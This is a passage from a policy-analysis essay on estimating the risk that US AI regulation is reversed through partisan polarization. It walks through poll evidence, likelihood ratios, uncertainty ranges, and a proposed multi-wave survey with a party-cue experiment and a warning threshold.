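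A ratio of 3 may be too high for lobbying. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. If industry fights AI laws wherever they are proposed, a lobbying campaign is weak evidence about whether the parties will split, though it may still be a good predictor of whether the law will survive.

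Choosing the question with the largest gap also exaggerates the danger. The AI Policy Institute poll that found a 14-point gap on local data centers also found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI, and that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans thought companies should not build systems until they could control them, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. Even if the true gap were the same on 20 questions in a poll of 1,000 adults, sampling error would typically make the largest measured gap about 6 points too big.

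A change of president can look like polarization, as it did when the parties swapped places on confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. An analyst who treated that 41-point swing as a signal with a likelihood ratio of 5 would wrongly raise the risk of reversal to 14.6%. In April 2023, the gap on whether regulating AI was important at all was only 11 points, with 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans saying it was, according to Fox News' *Regulate AI?*. Repeating that question would be a better test of polarization.

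The same problem affects views of AI companies, though less severely. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring some Republicans, as Axios suggested. That shift in their views could outlast his presidency or reverse when it ends. The analyst should also avoid counting Trump's return twice, once as hostile control and again as a poll signal.

The decimal places in a figure like 10.8% are useful only for checking the arithmetic. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of hostile control could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and the chance of polarization from 15% to 50%. Under hostile control, the chance of reversal could be 25% to 60% if the issue polarizes and 5% to 25% if it doesn't. Under friendly control, it could be 1% to 10%. Taking all the low values gives a total risk of about 3%, and taking all the high values gives about 30%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a poll that moves the central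 estimate by 2 points still leaves most of the uncertainty. Comparisons between two versions of a bill are more reliable than the totals, because both versions share most of the same uncertain inputs.

### A monitoring design

A survey that started in early 2027 could measure the gap several times before a new president takes office in January 2029. It would need five features, all decided before the first interview.

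The main measure should be the average partisan gap on about six specific rules, with identical wording every time. Good candidates are government tests before use, audits, incident reporting, a guaranteed off switch, safety tests before release and a ban on systems that developers can't control. Several of these currently have small gaps, so a split would be easy to see. The average should exclude questions about the government's record or the president's performance, but the survey could ask them separately to show how much of any change comes from views of the president.

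A sample of about 2,500 adults per wave is a reasonable compromise. If the errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on a change in the average gap would be about ±4.5 points, compared with ±7 for a single question. Reinterviewing the same people would reduce the margin further.

Polling twice a year would give a baseline and at least three later readings before 2029. Extra polls just before and just after a major AI law passes would help show what the law itself changed. Polling more often would mostly add cost, since one poll every few weeks would still be too noisy to reveal a gradual trend.

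After the six main questions, the survey should describe one real bill to everyone but tell a random half which party's leaders support it. The difference in Republican support between the halves shows how far Republicans would move if they learned who was behind the bill. With 500 Republicans in each half, the margin of error on that difference is about ±7 points, and combining four waves would halve that margin.

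The cue item also helps to estimate the causal share. If hearing that a bill has Democratic sponsors lowers Republican support by 12 points, and passing the bill would make another 40% of Republicans aware of those sponsors, then passing it would lower Republican support by about 5 points. This estimate is rough because a survey cue is weaker than months of news coverage but gets more attention than a headline people glance at.

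A threshold set in advance could trigger a warning if the average gap is at least 5 points wider than the baseline in two consecutive waves and falling Republican support accounts for most of the change. The condition on Republican support excludes gaps that widen mainly because Democratic support rises. The gap must also widen because support can fall without polarization. For example, support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, but the University of Maryland's survey found no significant difference between the parties.

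If the gap hasn't changed, sampling error would push a pair of waves past the 5-point threshold only about 0.2% of the time. If the gap has truly grown by 8 points, a pair would pass the threshold more than 80% of the time. Those figures alone imply a likelihood ratio of several hundred, which is far too high because real splits can be temporary. A single speech by a president, for example, might widen the gap for a year. If temporary splits set off the alarm for 20% of issues that never polarize, the ratio is only about 4. In the example above, an alarm would then raise the risk of reversal from 10.8% to about 14%, and a survey that set off no alarm would lower it to about 9%.

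The people running the survey should publish the likelihood ratio they intend to use and what they will do if the poll gap triggers a warning, such as seeking Republican sponsors or delaying a bill. They should also record their estimate of the reversal risk after every wave. By the early 2030s, anyone could compare those estimates with what happened to the laws.
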